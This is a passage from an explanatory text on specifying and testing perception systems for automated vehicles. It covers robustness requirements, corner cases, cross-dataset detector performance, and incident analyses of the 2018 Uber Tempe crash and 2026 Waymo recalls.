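VIF, or visual information fidelity, is an established estimate of how much of the original picture's information survives. Δ is set to 0 when people cannot see the change or when it improves the picture. Eight alterations, including frost, blur and noise, were chosen with the help of a checklist of hazards in computer vision. About 2,000 people then saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and judged whether each showed a car, giving 40,000 answers for altered images and 40,000 for the originals. The tolerated limit is the value of Δ at which people's performance becomes significantly worse, which is 0.84 for frost. A network must therefore be at least as accurate on images with frost up to that limit as it is on the originals. A second requirement, which can be checked without labels, is that the network should keep giving the same answers, right or wrong, up to a separate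 limit, which is 0.91 for frost.

None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. The size of the shortfall varied a great deal. With frost, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell only from 99.6% to 99.1%. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, altered contrast lowered it from 99.4% to 91.3%. The pass mark is also severe. A network passes only if

shortfall + 1.645 × standard error ≤ 0

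For ResNet-50 with added noise, the sum is 0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061, or about 0.015, so the network fails. But a network that was equally accurate on altered and original images would also fail this test about 95% of the time. The overall result is therefore weak evidence of a real loss of accuracy in networks that fell short by half a percentage point, but stronger evidence of one in a network that lost eight.

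This requirement covers weather and camera faults that local robustness leaves out, but it gives no guarantee for individual images because it concerns only average accuracy on a sample. It also compares a network only with its own performance on the original pictures. In the paper's example, a network that recognises a third of the originals and a third of the brightened versions satisfies the accuracy requirement. The human limits do not always apply to other sets of pictures. For the small, blurry CIFAR-10 pictures, the limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84. The study also covered only the task of judging whether a single picture contained a car. Adding frost to a photograph does not change which objects are in the scene, so it cannot introduce one that was not already there, such as a mattress in the street.

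### Objects that should not vanish

People know a lot about how the frames a car receives should follow from one another. Engineers can write this knowledge in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "in the next frame" to ordinary logic. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) introduces Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, a version for perception. Its formulas describe how the boxes around objects relate in space and how those relations change over time.

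A simplified rule against vanishing objects might read:

Always, for every object o: if o is in full view and away from the edge of the image, then in the next frame there is an object o′ with the same label and overlap(o, o′) ≥ 0.3

Overlap here means the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. The person at the kerb moves 14 centimetres between frames, so if the box is 60 centimetres wide, the overlap is (60 − 14) / (60 + 14), or about 0.62, and the rule holds. The rule fails if the object's label switches from "pedestrian" to "road sign" in the next frame, as in the example from Burton and colleagues. Software can find such failures in ordinary unlabelled recordings, or while the car is driving.

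Even this rule can report an error when the detector is right. A person sprinting at 5 metres per second moves 50 centimetres between frames, which reduces the overlap to about 0.09. Engineers could compare the new box with a predicted position instead. Spatial rules have exceptions as well. The rule that two solid objects never occupy the same space fails when a detector correctly draws a box around a driver inside the box around a car.

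More seriously, a consistent error passes the check. If a detector never reports the person behind the mattress, no object disappears between frames for the check to catch. The same logic can express the patterns of missed detections that Salay and colleagues consider dangerous, but to check for them, someone has to establish which objects were really there.

### From stopping distance to detection range

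Another approach is to specify the behaviour of the whole car first and work back to what its learned parts must achieve, as the computer scientist Sanjit Seshia and colleagues recommend. For example, the requirement "the car shall stop before it reaches a person" concerns positions and speeds, and engineers can use it to calculate how large an error in perception the car can tolerate. If the detector's errors stay within this bound, which researchers call a perception contract, the rest of the car is guaranteed to stop it in time.

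For a person in the car's path, the detector needs a range of at least

R = v(t_d + t_r) + v² / 2a + e + s

where v is the speed, t_d the longest permitted delay in detecting the person, t_r the time from detection to braking, and a the deceleration. The planner decides when to brake from the reported distance, so e allows for the largest overestimate of that distance, and s is the gap that should remain. Assume a delay of half a second, which is five missed frames at ten frames a second, another half-second before braking, an overestimate of 1 metre and a gap of 2 metres.

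| Speed | Deceleration | Required range |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 6 m/s² (dry road) | 17 m |
| 50 km/h | 6 m/s² (dry road) | 33 m |
| 50 km/h | 3 m/s² (wet road) | 49 m |
| 120 km/h | 6 m/s² (dry road) | 129 m |

The contract for a dry street at 50 km/h might then read: "When a person in the car's path is 33 metres away and in full view, the detector shall report that person after no more than five missed frames, and shall not overestimate the distance by more than 1 metre." The person in the earlier example stepped off the kerb 40 metres ahead, which leaves enough room on a dry road, but on a wet road only if the car is driving at about 44 km/h or less. The perception requirement therefore depends on the weather as well as the speed.

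The contract also shows why accuracy per frame is a poor measure. Suppose the detector misses a person in 10% of frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the person in all of the first six frames would be 0.1⁶, or one in a million. But successive frames look alike, so a detector that misses a person in one frame is likely to miss them in the next. If the detector missed the person in either all six frames or none, the chance of missing all six would be one in ten.

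The contract needs another clause that limits false detections, because a detector that reported people everywhere would satisfy it. It also assumes that the person is in view. If someone can step out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, the car must pass at no more than about 27 km/h, or its designers must assume that people will not do this. Arithmetic proves that the car stops if the detector keeps to the contract, but the contract contains the word "person", so engineers can only test whether the detector keeps to it on a sample of people.

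### What engineers write down in practice

*Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reports seven group interviews with 19 practitioners from five companies about how they specify the perception systems they build. The researchers held the interviews between December 2021 and April 2022, and found participants through the Swedish car industry and their own contacts. The group is small, and the interviews predate some of the recent move towards end-to-end systems, but the accounts are detailed.

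Some participants do derive requirements for components from requirements for the whole vehicle. One described starting with a limit of one collision in a billion hours and dividing it among the parts of the system. Another described assigning pedestrian detection to several algorithms and sensors in parallel, so that no single component has to meet an impossible target. This method tends to fail for the learned parts, though. One participant rejected the V-model because it would be "impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements". Teams rely heavily on the operational design domain and on scenarios, which describe particular situations on the road and how they unfold. They begin with rough requirements, test the vehicle, and refine the requirements based on what they see.

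Participants found it harder still to turn a requirement for the car into one for its training data. Part of this translation is simple arithmetic. If a detector must place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position, and the labels on the images may be off by 20 centimetres, the detector has to stay within 30 centimetres of the labels to show that it meets the requirement. But engineers can't calculate in this way how precise the labels must be for training to produce a detector that good. One participant said that the answer depends on how the software works, so system engineers pass their requirements to developers, who have to work out what the data should look like, and details get lost on the way. Another said that measurable properties of an image, such as sharpness, have no simple relation to how well a network performs on it.

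Habibullah and colleagues also found that some participants were unsure what targets to set. One asked whether finding every object would be good enough if half of the detections were false. Another did not know how to tell whether a data set included enough variety among children, rather than just enough children. Customers sometimes set precise labelling requirements that could not be met with their own images.

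Participants said that engineers can overlook rare situations when studying how the data are distributed, and that real examples are difficult to collect safely, which makes realistic simulation difficult. Annotators also often disagree about how to label these situations. One company asked its annotators to mark whether each vehicle was in the same lane as the camera car, and they could not agree on what to do while the camera car was changing lanes.

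## What makes a scene unfamiliar, and what it does to a trained detector

An unfamiliar scene is one that a detector's training data represent poorly. People in the industry often call these scenes "edge cases" or "corner cases", but the terms cover at least four different problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. The car may be driving somewhere unlike the place where the data were collected. It may encounter something rare, or something the detector has no label for. Or its sensors may record an ordinary street badly.

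### Four kinds of unfamiliar scene

Distribution shift is a difference between the statistics of the training data and those of the data a detector encounters in use. Suppose engineers train a detector in Boston and the car then drives in Singapore. Even on ordinary Singapore streets, the buildings, plants and road markings differ from Boston's and traffic keeps to the left, so almost every frame is a little unlike the training data. A shift can also build up in a single city. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) distinguish a slow shift over time, caused for example by fashion, new technology or ageing sensors, from a domain mismatch, in which the developers' data came from a different region or camera to begin with.

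The long tail is the many kinds of event that are each rare but together common enough to matter. These events can involve ordinary objects. A detector's training data may include thousands of trees but none lying across a lane. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of rare event, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million kilometres on average. The car then meets some rare event about every 1,000 kilometres. If engineers collect 10 million kilometres of training data, each kind has a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of not appearing in it. About 3,700 kinds will be missing, and a car will meet one of those roughly every 2,700 kilometres.

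An unknown object belongs to no class in the training data, but it can still appear often on the road. E-scooters, for example, soon became common in many cities after they arrived, but existing detectors had no class for their riders.

In impaired sensing, the street may be normal but the sensors record it badly because of low sun, fog, dirt on the lens or a damaged camera.

The person at the kerb can be unfamiliar in any of these ways. In a new country, the person may wear clothes that rarely appear in the training images (distribution shift). The person may be carrying a mattress (long tail), riding a vehicle invented after the annotators labelled the images (unknown object), or standing in front of the setting sun (impaired sensing). These problems can also occur together. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) adds artificial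 fog to Lost and Found, a collection of pictures of unexpected objects on the road, because existing tests rarely cover both problems at once.

### The same distinctions in notation

Let p_train(x) be the probability of the input x in the training data, and p_use(x) its probability while the car drives in its operational design domain (ODD). Distribution shift means that p_train and p_use differ. If e(x) is the detector's error rate on inputs like x, its average error in use is

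E_use = Σ p_use(x) · e(x)

Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 12% at night. If 90% of the pedestrians in the test data appear by day, its average miss rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%. The same detector will miss 7% of pedestrians in a taxi service that encounters half of them at night. In practice, shift usually raises the error rate by more than this, because e(x) also tends to be higher where p_train(x) is low and the detector had few examples to learn from.

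The long tail causes trouble even without a shift. If the training data match the road perfectly (p_train = p_use), an event that is rare on the road is equally rare in the data. For an unknown object, the correct label y has p_train(y) = 0.

Schmidt and colleagues distinguish the state of the world, written here as w, from what the sensor S records, x = S(w). Dirt or glare impairs sensing by changing S but not w. If glare is so strong that a street with a person and the same street without one give the same picture (S(w₁) = S(w₂)), no detector can tell them apart from that picture, regardless of its training. Light fog changes the picture but leaves the person visible, so a detector trained on foggy scenes could do better.

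### Published lists of corner cases

*Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019) gives an early formal definition, in which a corner case is present when there is a relevant object or class in a relevant location that the system could not predict. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) adopts that definition and sorts corner cases into five levels by how hard they are to detect in theory. This table lists the levels from easiest to hardest. The examples come from the paper, and the last column relates each level to the four kinds above.

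| Level | Examples | Closest kind |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Dead pixels, a leaf on the windscreen, glare at the end of a tunnel | Impaired sensing |
| Domain | Heavy snow, a holiday drive from continental Europe to Britain | Distribution shift |
| Object | A bear in a residential street, a person with a wheeled walking frame | Unknown object, or long tail if a suitable class exists |
| Scene | A fallen tree, a demonstration filling the street | Long tail |
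| Scenario | A person stepping out from behind a parked trailer | Long tail, though often not a problem of perception |

Breitenstein and colleagues consider only cameras. Heidecker and colleagues later added the corresponding faults of other sensors, such as errors in a lidar's laser beams, and *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) builds on their work.

Such lists help plan data collection, and Breitenstein and colleagues describe theirs as close to stage directions for recording test scenes. Schmidt and colleagues object that the examples reflect what people find difficult, regardless of what the training data contain. Breitenstein and colleagues list a rush-hour traffic jam as an anomaly, but Schmidt and colleagues point out that BMW's and Daimler's Level 3 systems operate only in traffic jams, so an empty road would be more unusual for their detectors. The person behind the trailer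 raises a different problem, because a detector may easily recognise the person once they are visible. The remedy is to drive slowly past parked vehicles.

Schmidt and colleagues instead call an input x with label y a corner case if its probability under the training distribution is close to zero, p_train(x, y) ≈ 0. The definition rightly depends on the training data, so snow is a corner case for a detector trained in summer until engineers add enough snowy scenes. But a camera almost never records exactly the same image twice, so even the most ordinary image has a probability close to zero. Engineers therefore have to decide which images count as similar, both to apply this definition and to design methods that flag unfamiliar inputs in a moving car.

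### How a trained detector goes wrong

Most detectors choose from a fixed list of classes. The network calculates a score z for each class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the list is pedestrian, cyclist, car and background, where "background" means that there is nothing to report. A deer stands by the road, and its scores are 2.0, 1.0, −1.0 and 1.5. Softmax gives 49% for pedestrian, 18% for cyclist, 2% for car and 30% for background. The percentages always add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so the deer has to be classified as something on the list. If every score were 10 points lower, which would suggest that none of the classes fits well, the percentages would be exactly the same, because softmax uses only the differences between the scores. For this reason, Abrecht and colleagues warn against reading such percentages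 as the probability that the detector is right.

A detector can also classify an unknown object as background instead of assigning it to a known class. During training, everything without a box counts as background, including objects for which the annotators had no class, so a detector may learn to ignore them. A wrong label is often better than none, because a car will also brake for a deer labelled as a pedestrian, but it can cause errors in predicting how the object will move. Abrecht and colleagues note that a detector without a class for e-scooter riders would generally take them for pedestrians. In two seconds, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 3 metres, while a scooter at 20 km/h covers about 11. Tracking can correct the prediction, but only after several frames.

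Some detectors score each class separately, so all the scores can be low at once. If none reaches the threshold, the software discards the object, and the planner never receives the network's weak evidence of it.

Detectors also make errors by relying on shortcuts, which are clues that go with the right answer in the training data but not everywhere else. Pedestrians in the data mostly stand on pavements and crossings, so the surroundings help to predict the label, and training rewards any clue that helps. Abrecht and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers pasted a guitar onto a picture of a monkey. The detector then reported a person, presumably because guitars appeared mostly with people in the training pictures.

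These weaknesses persist for rare cases because the training loss is an average in which each example counts equally. Suppose one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair, and the average loss is 2.3 for wheelchair users and 0.11 for everyone else, the earlier values for scores of 0.1 and 0.9. Reducing the loss for wheelchair users to 0.11 would lower the overall average by 0.001 × 2.19, or about 0.002. Reducing it for everyone else from 0.11 to 0.105 would lower the overall average by about 0.005, more than twice as much. Training can make both improvements, but the signal for the tiny one is stronger.

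Safety engineers weigh errors by risk, which Abrecht and colleagues describe as exposure multiplied by severity. The usual training loss accounts only for exposure, or how often something occurs, so it penalizes mistaking a person for road surface no more than mistaking a bus for a truck. Engineers can give rare or dangerous cases extra weight, or show them to the network more often. In *FOMO-3D*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2026), who work mainly at the self-driving company Waabi, say that such methods have had limited success, often at the expense of common classes, because they still draw on the same few examples. *GA-EIRFS* (2026) reports that showing rare objects more often during training slightly raised one lidar detector's average score on the five rarest classes, from 39.3 to 41.0, without lowering its score on the five most common, which went from 71.2 to 71.6.

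### A new country or a new camera

These scores are average precision (AP), the usual measure in this field. Precision is the share of reported objects that are really there, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. AP averages precision over the full range of recall, and a perfect detector scores 100. An AP of 30 does not mean the detector finds 30% of the objects. The mean AP over all classes is called mAP.

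The best-known early experiment on moving a detector between countries is *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020), in which Wang, Chen and colleagues trained the same lidar detector separately on five public driving datasets. These included KITTI, recorded in clear weather and daylight around Karlsruhe, Germany, and a dataset from Waymo's cars in Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. On unobstructed cars within 30 metres in the Waymo data, the detector trained on Waymo's own scenes reached an average precision (AP) of 85.3, while the one trained on KITTI reached 11.9.

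The detector trained in Germany found most of the American cars but scored low because it drew their boxes too small. A box counted as correct only if its overlap with the true box was above 0.7. A box in the right place but 12% too small in length, width and height has an overlap of 0.88³, or 0.68, and counts as a miss. When Wang and colleagues kept the position and direction of each detected car but corrected its size, the score rose from 11.9 to 77.1. In the reverse test, on KITTI, detectors trained elsewhere found about as many cars as the one trained on KITTI once the required overlap was lowered to 0.4.

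The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pick-up truck about 5 metres long, and in Germany it was the 4-metre Volkswagen Golf. Lidar measures only the near side of a car, so the detector has to estimate its full size from the cars in its training data. The inputs differ between the two countries, and the same laser points can also require a longer box in the United States than in Germany. Wang and colleagues rescaled the cars in the German training data to the average American size, which raised the AP to 53.3. Retraining with ten labelled Waymo scenes raised it to 70.9.

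Detectors that use a camera instead of lidar also lose most of their score on data sets they weren't trained on. In *MAGneT-3D*, Kotb, Meier and colleagues (2026) trained several detectors on video from a single front camera and tested each on four data sets. They trained StreamPETR, an established design, on nuScenes, a widely used data set from Boston and Singapore. It reached an mAP of 26.5 on held-out nuScenes scenes and between 4.8 and 8.2 on the other three data sets. Their own design did better, but its score also fell, from 28.5 to an average of 12.3.

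Differences between cameras may explain this better than geography. After training on the Waymo data, StreamPETR scored 34.5 on that data but only 0.8 on data that the taxi company Lyft had recorded around Palo Alto, which is next to Mountain View. The cameras differed far more than the streets. Waymo's front camera has a focal length of 2,059 pixels and one of Lyft's has 844, so a person 1.7 metres tall and 40 metres away is about 88 pixels high in the Waymo picture and 36 in the Lyft picture. A network that had learned from Waymo pictures to judge distance only by a person's height in the picture would place the person in the Lyft picture 98 metres away.

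Kotb and colleagues also measured a shortcut in StreamPETR, which detected objects almost only where they usually appear in its training images. The detector starts its search from positions that it learns during training and that stay fixed afterwards. After training on nuScenes, where the front camera covers 70 degrees, its detections on a Chinese data set with a wider camera stayed within 73 degrees, although labelled objects appeared across 92.

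Researchers can separate the effect of a new city from that of a new camera by splitting nuScenes by city, because the cars that recorded it carried the same sensors in Boston and Singapore. In *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of each network in Boston, one trained only on Singapore and the other on both cities.

| Tested in Boston | Trained on Singapore | Trained on both cities |
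|---|---|---|
| Object detection from cameras (mAP, higher is better) | 10.2 | 16.5 |
| Map of the surroundings (overlap with the true map, %) | 43.5 | 76.0 |
| Planned path, average distance from the path actually driven | 1.05 m | 0.87 m |
| Planned paths that would hit something | 0.44% | 0.37% |

The networks trained on both cities also had more than twice as many examples, 28,130 against 12,435, so the missing city cannot account for the whole difference. The planned paths worsened much less than the detections. One likely reason is that a car mostly keeps moving as it was a second ago, so a planner can often come close to the recorded path without perceiving much.

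Qian and colleagues also tried to fill the gap by training the detector on generated street scenes before the real Singapore data. The mAP in Boston rose to 13.1 when the generated scenes imitated the look of Boston, but reached only 11.2 when they imitated Singapore. The real data were the same in both cases, so at least some of the loss seems to come from the city's unfamiliar look and not just from the smaller number of examples.

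Moving a car to a new city can also cause problems unrelated to perception. A car that learned to drive in Singapore could detect every object in Boston correctly and still drive on the wrong side of the road. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that driving policies from Singapore did much better in Boston and Pittsburgh after its method adapted them to those cities without examples of people driving there.

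### Fog, snow and darkness

In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) tested how well detectors trained on clean images work on degraded ones. They applied 15 artificial disturbances, including snow, frost, blur and electronic noise, to street scenes from the German data set Cityscapes, each at five strengths. Faster R-CNN, a standard detector at the time, scored an average precision (AP) of 36.4 on the original images and an average of 12.2 on the altered ones. Hu and colleagues found a loss of just half a percentage point for a standard network with frost, but their network only had to judge whether an image contained a car, while a street detector has to find and outline many small objects. On PASCAL VOC, a data set of simpler images, Faster R-CNN kept 60% of its score, compared with a third on Cityscapes.

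A separate test used more realistic fog. In fog, the share of light that reaches the camera directly from an object at distance d is exp(−βd), where β measures the fog's density. In the thickest fog tested, β was 0.02 per metre, so 45% of the light from a person 40 metres away arrived directly. The detector's AP fell to 18.7, about half its score in clear air. In the thinnest fog (β = 0.005), AP was 30.2.

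Michaelis and colleagues also tried real conditions, with detectors trained only on clear weather or only on daytime pictures.

| Training pictures | Test pictures | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | Clear weather | 27.8 |
| Clear weather | Rain | 27.6 |
| Clear weather | Snow | 23.6 |
| Day | Day | 30.0 |
| Day | Night | 21.5 |

Rain seems harmless here, but many of the pictures labelled "rainy" show only wet roads. Artificial disturbances can be harsher than anything a car usually meets, while real images tend to show milder weather than a car meets on a bad day, because few people film in a downpour. The true effect of weather on this detector probably lies between the results of the two kinds of test.

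How much a disturbance changes a picture is a poor predictor of how much it harms detection. Fog changes nearly every pixel but leaves outlines and fine patterns largely intact, while one kind of noise ruins the detector's performance by changing only a few pixels. Michaelis and colleagues found that detectors tended, though only weakly, to perform better under disturbances that changed pixel values more. This suggests that the detector depends heavily on fine texture, a shortcut that works well in clear pictures. To test this, they added copies of the training pictures repainted in the textures of random paintings, so that objects could no longer be identified by texture. The detector's score rose from 12.2 to 17.2 on disturbed Cityscapes pictures and from 18.7 to 26.2 in the thickest fog, but hardly changed on clear pictures.

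Detectors have improved a great deal since 2019, so these figures do not describe a modern vehicle, but the weakness remains. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, tested end-to-end systems with dense fog, changes in brightness and noise. They let the networks adjust some of their weights while processing the disturbed recordings. On average, this recovered only 36% of the planned path's lost accuracy and removed only 30% of the increase in collisions.

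### Rare objects, and how an average hides them

A lidar detector's accuracy on nuScenes can vary widely between classes. *Voxel Densification for Serialized 3D Object Detection* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists an overall mAP of 68.0 for LION, one of several recent designs it covers. LION scores 89.6 for pedestrians and 87.9 for cars, but 44.4 for trailers and 28.5 for construction vehicles. Rarity is only part of the explanation, because LION scores 75.6 for motorcycles, which are uncommon enough that researchers often use them as a stand-in for rare objects. Motorcycles look rather alike, whereas the construction vehicle class includes anything from a small digger to a crane.

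mAP gives every class the same weight, so poor detection of one class lowers the total, but poor detection of a group within a class may not show in it at all. Suppose a test contains 10,000 pedestrians, 50 of whom use wheelchairs, and engineers compare two versions of a detector.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| People on foot found | 9,552 of 9,950 (96%) | 9,652 of 9,950 (97%) |
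| Wheelchair users found | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| All pedestrians found | 9,582 of 10,000 (95.8%) | 9,662 of 10,000 (96.6%) |

The new version misses four out of five wheelchair users, but its overall figure is better, so a team that looked only at that figure would install it. Separate results for each group would reveal the problem, but only if somebody had thought of the group, labelled its members, and included enough of them in the test. If the test contained only five wheelchair users, and the old version found three and the new one found one, the difference could easily be chance.

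Many tests of "rare" objects use objects that are not very rare. The nuScenes training data contain 11,050 labelled boxes around construction vehicles, according to *GA-EIRFS*, even if many show the same machine in successive frames. *SearchAD* (2026) criticises treating motorcycles and bicycles as rare, because this leaves out most of the variety in the long tail. It offers a collection with 90 rare classes, drawn from existing driving data. An earlier collection, CODA, contains unusual scenes from KITTI, nuScenes and a Chinese data set.

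Collections like these show whether a detector finds a strange object, but not whether the car would respond appropriately. *CoLT-Drive* (2026) tests this by inserting a rare object into a driving scene and changing only the object or its position. Since everything else stays the same, any change in the chosen manoeuvre must come from the object or its position. A cardboard box and a concrete block of the same size may call for different manoeuvres, and a system can name both correctly but still respond to them in the same way.

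### From data sets to vehicles on the road

Results like these can make a deployed vehicle look worse than it is. Most of the detectors were research models that used a single type of sensor and were trained on a few tens of thousands of frames. A company that runs driverless taxis combines several sensors and can collect data in a new city before it carries passengers there, whereas the cross-city tests withheld all labelled data from the second city. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, ten labelled scenes were enough to recover most of the lost performance. The ODD may also exclude thick fog, but this works only if the vehicle can recognise that the fog is thick.

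Other features of the tests make detectors look better than they are. The nuScenes annotators labelled 23 types of object, but the standard detection test scores only ten classes. A detector loses no points for missing something that nobody labelled, so a test with a fixed list of classes doesn't measure how well it detects unknown objects. Abrecht and colleagues add that test data come mostly from common situations and that the usual scores count near and distant objects equally, although near ones usually matter more for safety.

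Recorded data also can't show the consequences of a system's mistakes. In the nuScenes tests by Fang and colleagues, the system plans a path, but the recording continues along the path the human driver took. If the plan would have taken the car a metre to the left, the next frame still shows the view from the middle of the lane. On the road, the car would be in a slightly different place, perhaps one less like its training data, and the next error could be larger. It might equally get a better view of the obstacle and correct itself.

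A data set can give an estimate of e(x), the error under chosen conditions, but the risk also depends on p_use(x), how often a vehicle meets those conditions. A detector that loses half its score in thick fog adds little danger in a dry city where the operator parks the cars when fog is forecast. The same detector could be very dangerous on a motorway where fog can form within minutes.

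## Four road failures and the part perception played in them

A detector's errors on recorded data harm nobody, but on the road an error becomes dangerous when the vehicle acts on it and someone or something is in the way. A car can also drive dangerously when its detector has worked well, if a later step makes poor use of the detector's description of the scene. Investigators therefore have to trace an incident back step by step to find out what part perception played.

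### The chain from a road condition to dangerous driving

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), complements ISO 26262 by covering hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. It traces these hazards through a chain of causes. A triggering condition, such as low sun or a person carrying a mattress, exposes a weakness in the system, which the standard calls a functional insufficiency. Some part of the system then produces a wrong output, such as a list of objects that leaves out the person. As a result, the vehicle behaves hazardously, for example by driving on without braking.

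The weakness can be in the specification, if the engineers' statement of what the system should do is wrong or incomplete. The airbag that opened over a pothole is an example, because its software did exactly what the engineers asked for. The weakness can also be in performance, if the system cannot do what the specification demands. Learned perception blurs this distinction. When a detector misses the person behind the mattress, one engineer may blame its performance, while another may reply that nobody specified how to recognise such a person.

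Engineers can break the chain of events at any point. They can keep the vehicle away from the condition, correct the weakness, add a check that catches the wrong output, or make the vehicle drive more cautiously when its perception is uncertain.

It helps to ask where the first serious error in an incident arose. A vehicle can fail to see, to understand or to respond. It fails to see if its description of the surroundings omits something important. It fails to understand if the description includes the object but gives it the wrong label, predicted movement or meaning for traffic, for instance if the software registers a row of cones but still treats the lane behind them as open. It fails to respond if the description is good enough but the planned path or speed is dangerous.

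### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV carrying Uber's experimental ADS struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at about 72 km/h, with an Uber employee behind the wheel to supervise the system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, reconstructed the system's outputs from its records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

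| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
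| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The car did see her, in the sense used here, because its radar detected her from about 110 metres away. It needed about 43 metres to stop, assuming the same half-second delay and braking as in the earlier examples.

The system did not detect that she was crossing, although its sensors had picked up her movement. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history. Without earlier positions it could not calculate a velocity, so it predicted that the object would stay where it was. When the label stayed the same for long enough, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Neither prediction brought her into the car's path. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves about 6 metres sideways in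 the 4.4 seconds between the first detection and the last row of the table, which is nearly the width of two lanes.

None of the labels was "pedestrian". The NTSB found that Uber had designed the system without considering pedestrians who cross the road away from a marked crossing. This was an insufficiency of specification, and the missing requirement was easy to state, since everybody knows that people cross in such places. The unstable labels were a performance insufficiency. They would have done much less harm if the tracker had kept the object's past positions regardless of its label, and Uber changed the software to do this after the crash. The rule against vanishing objects described earlier would have flagged every label switch in the table without anyone having to identify the object.

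The car's response made matters worse. The system planned to steer around the object 1.5 seconds before impact, but at 1.2 seconds it calculated that this was no longer possible. It then delayed emergency action for one second. Uber had built in this delay to give the system time to check the hazard and the human time to take over, because the system raised false alarms and braking hard without reason is also dangerous. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard when doing so could not prevent a collision. The car hit her at about 63 km/h.

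Rough arithmetic shows that when the label first changed to "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and could still have stopped. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was about 22 metres away. Immediate braking at 6 metres per second squared would not have prevented the collision, but it would have lowered the speed at impact to roughly 37 km/h.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while looking at a mobile phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while its system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and its simpler system avoided the collision in 17 of them. So the crash is weak evidence that the technology of 2018 could not recognise a person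 with a bicycle, and better evidence for the earlier suggestion that a car should be able to brake for an obstacle without knowing what it is.

### A flooded road, 2026

Manufacturers in the United States must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes their reports. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes an incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of a road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). The taxi detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but drove on. Waymo owns all 3,791 vehicles covered by the recall, so "recall" here means a change to their software or operating rules.

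The car clearly detected the water, and it must have treated it as a hazard to some degree, because it slowed down. Waymo describes the defect as a failure of response, in which a car on a faster road may slow but not stop when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable.

But the word "may" leaves a question about perception open. Water hides the road beneath it, so a car usually has to act on an estimate of the depth. Let p be the probability that the water is too deep, H the harm from driving into deep water, and h the harm from stopping for a shallow puddle with traffic behind. Stopping is the better choice if

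p · H > (1 − p) · h

If H is 50 times h, the car should stop whenever p is above 1/51, or about 2%. A car might drive on because its software put p at 1% when the true figure was 60%, which is an error of understanding. It might also estimate p correctly but give too little weight to H, which is an error of response. In either case, the car would slow down and enter the water. Waymo does not explain which error occurred, or whether its software weighs probabilities this way at all, and the space on the form for the cause of the defect is blank.

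On the day of the incident, Waymo applied an interim remedy. It narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) to exclude times and places with a higher risk of floods on faster roads, using weather-related controls and changes to the maps. In the notation used earlier, this lowers p_use(x), the probability of meeting a flood, but doesn't change e(x), the error rate once the car meets one. Such a remedy takes effect quickly and doesn't require engineers to know the cause of the error. However, it depends on how well someone can predict where roads will flood, and some floods, such as those from a burst water main, can happen on a dry day.

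In May, Waymo was still developing a final remedy, and NHTSA sent the company a letter requiring it to describe that remedy in an amended report. In the flood case, Waymo's car had detected the hazard. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's driver assistance system in poor visibility concerns a different problem, which is whether a system detects when it cannot see well.

### Closed freeway lanes, 2026

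It is much less clear which step failed when Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo also wrote, lists at least 13 cases in the spring of 2026. In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction on 18 May. The recall covers 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system, all able to drive on freeways without a human.

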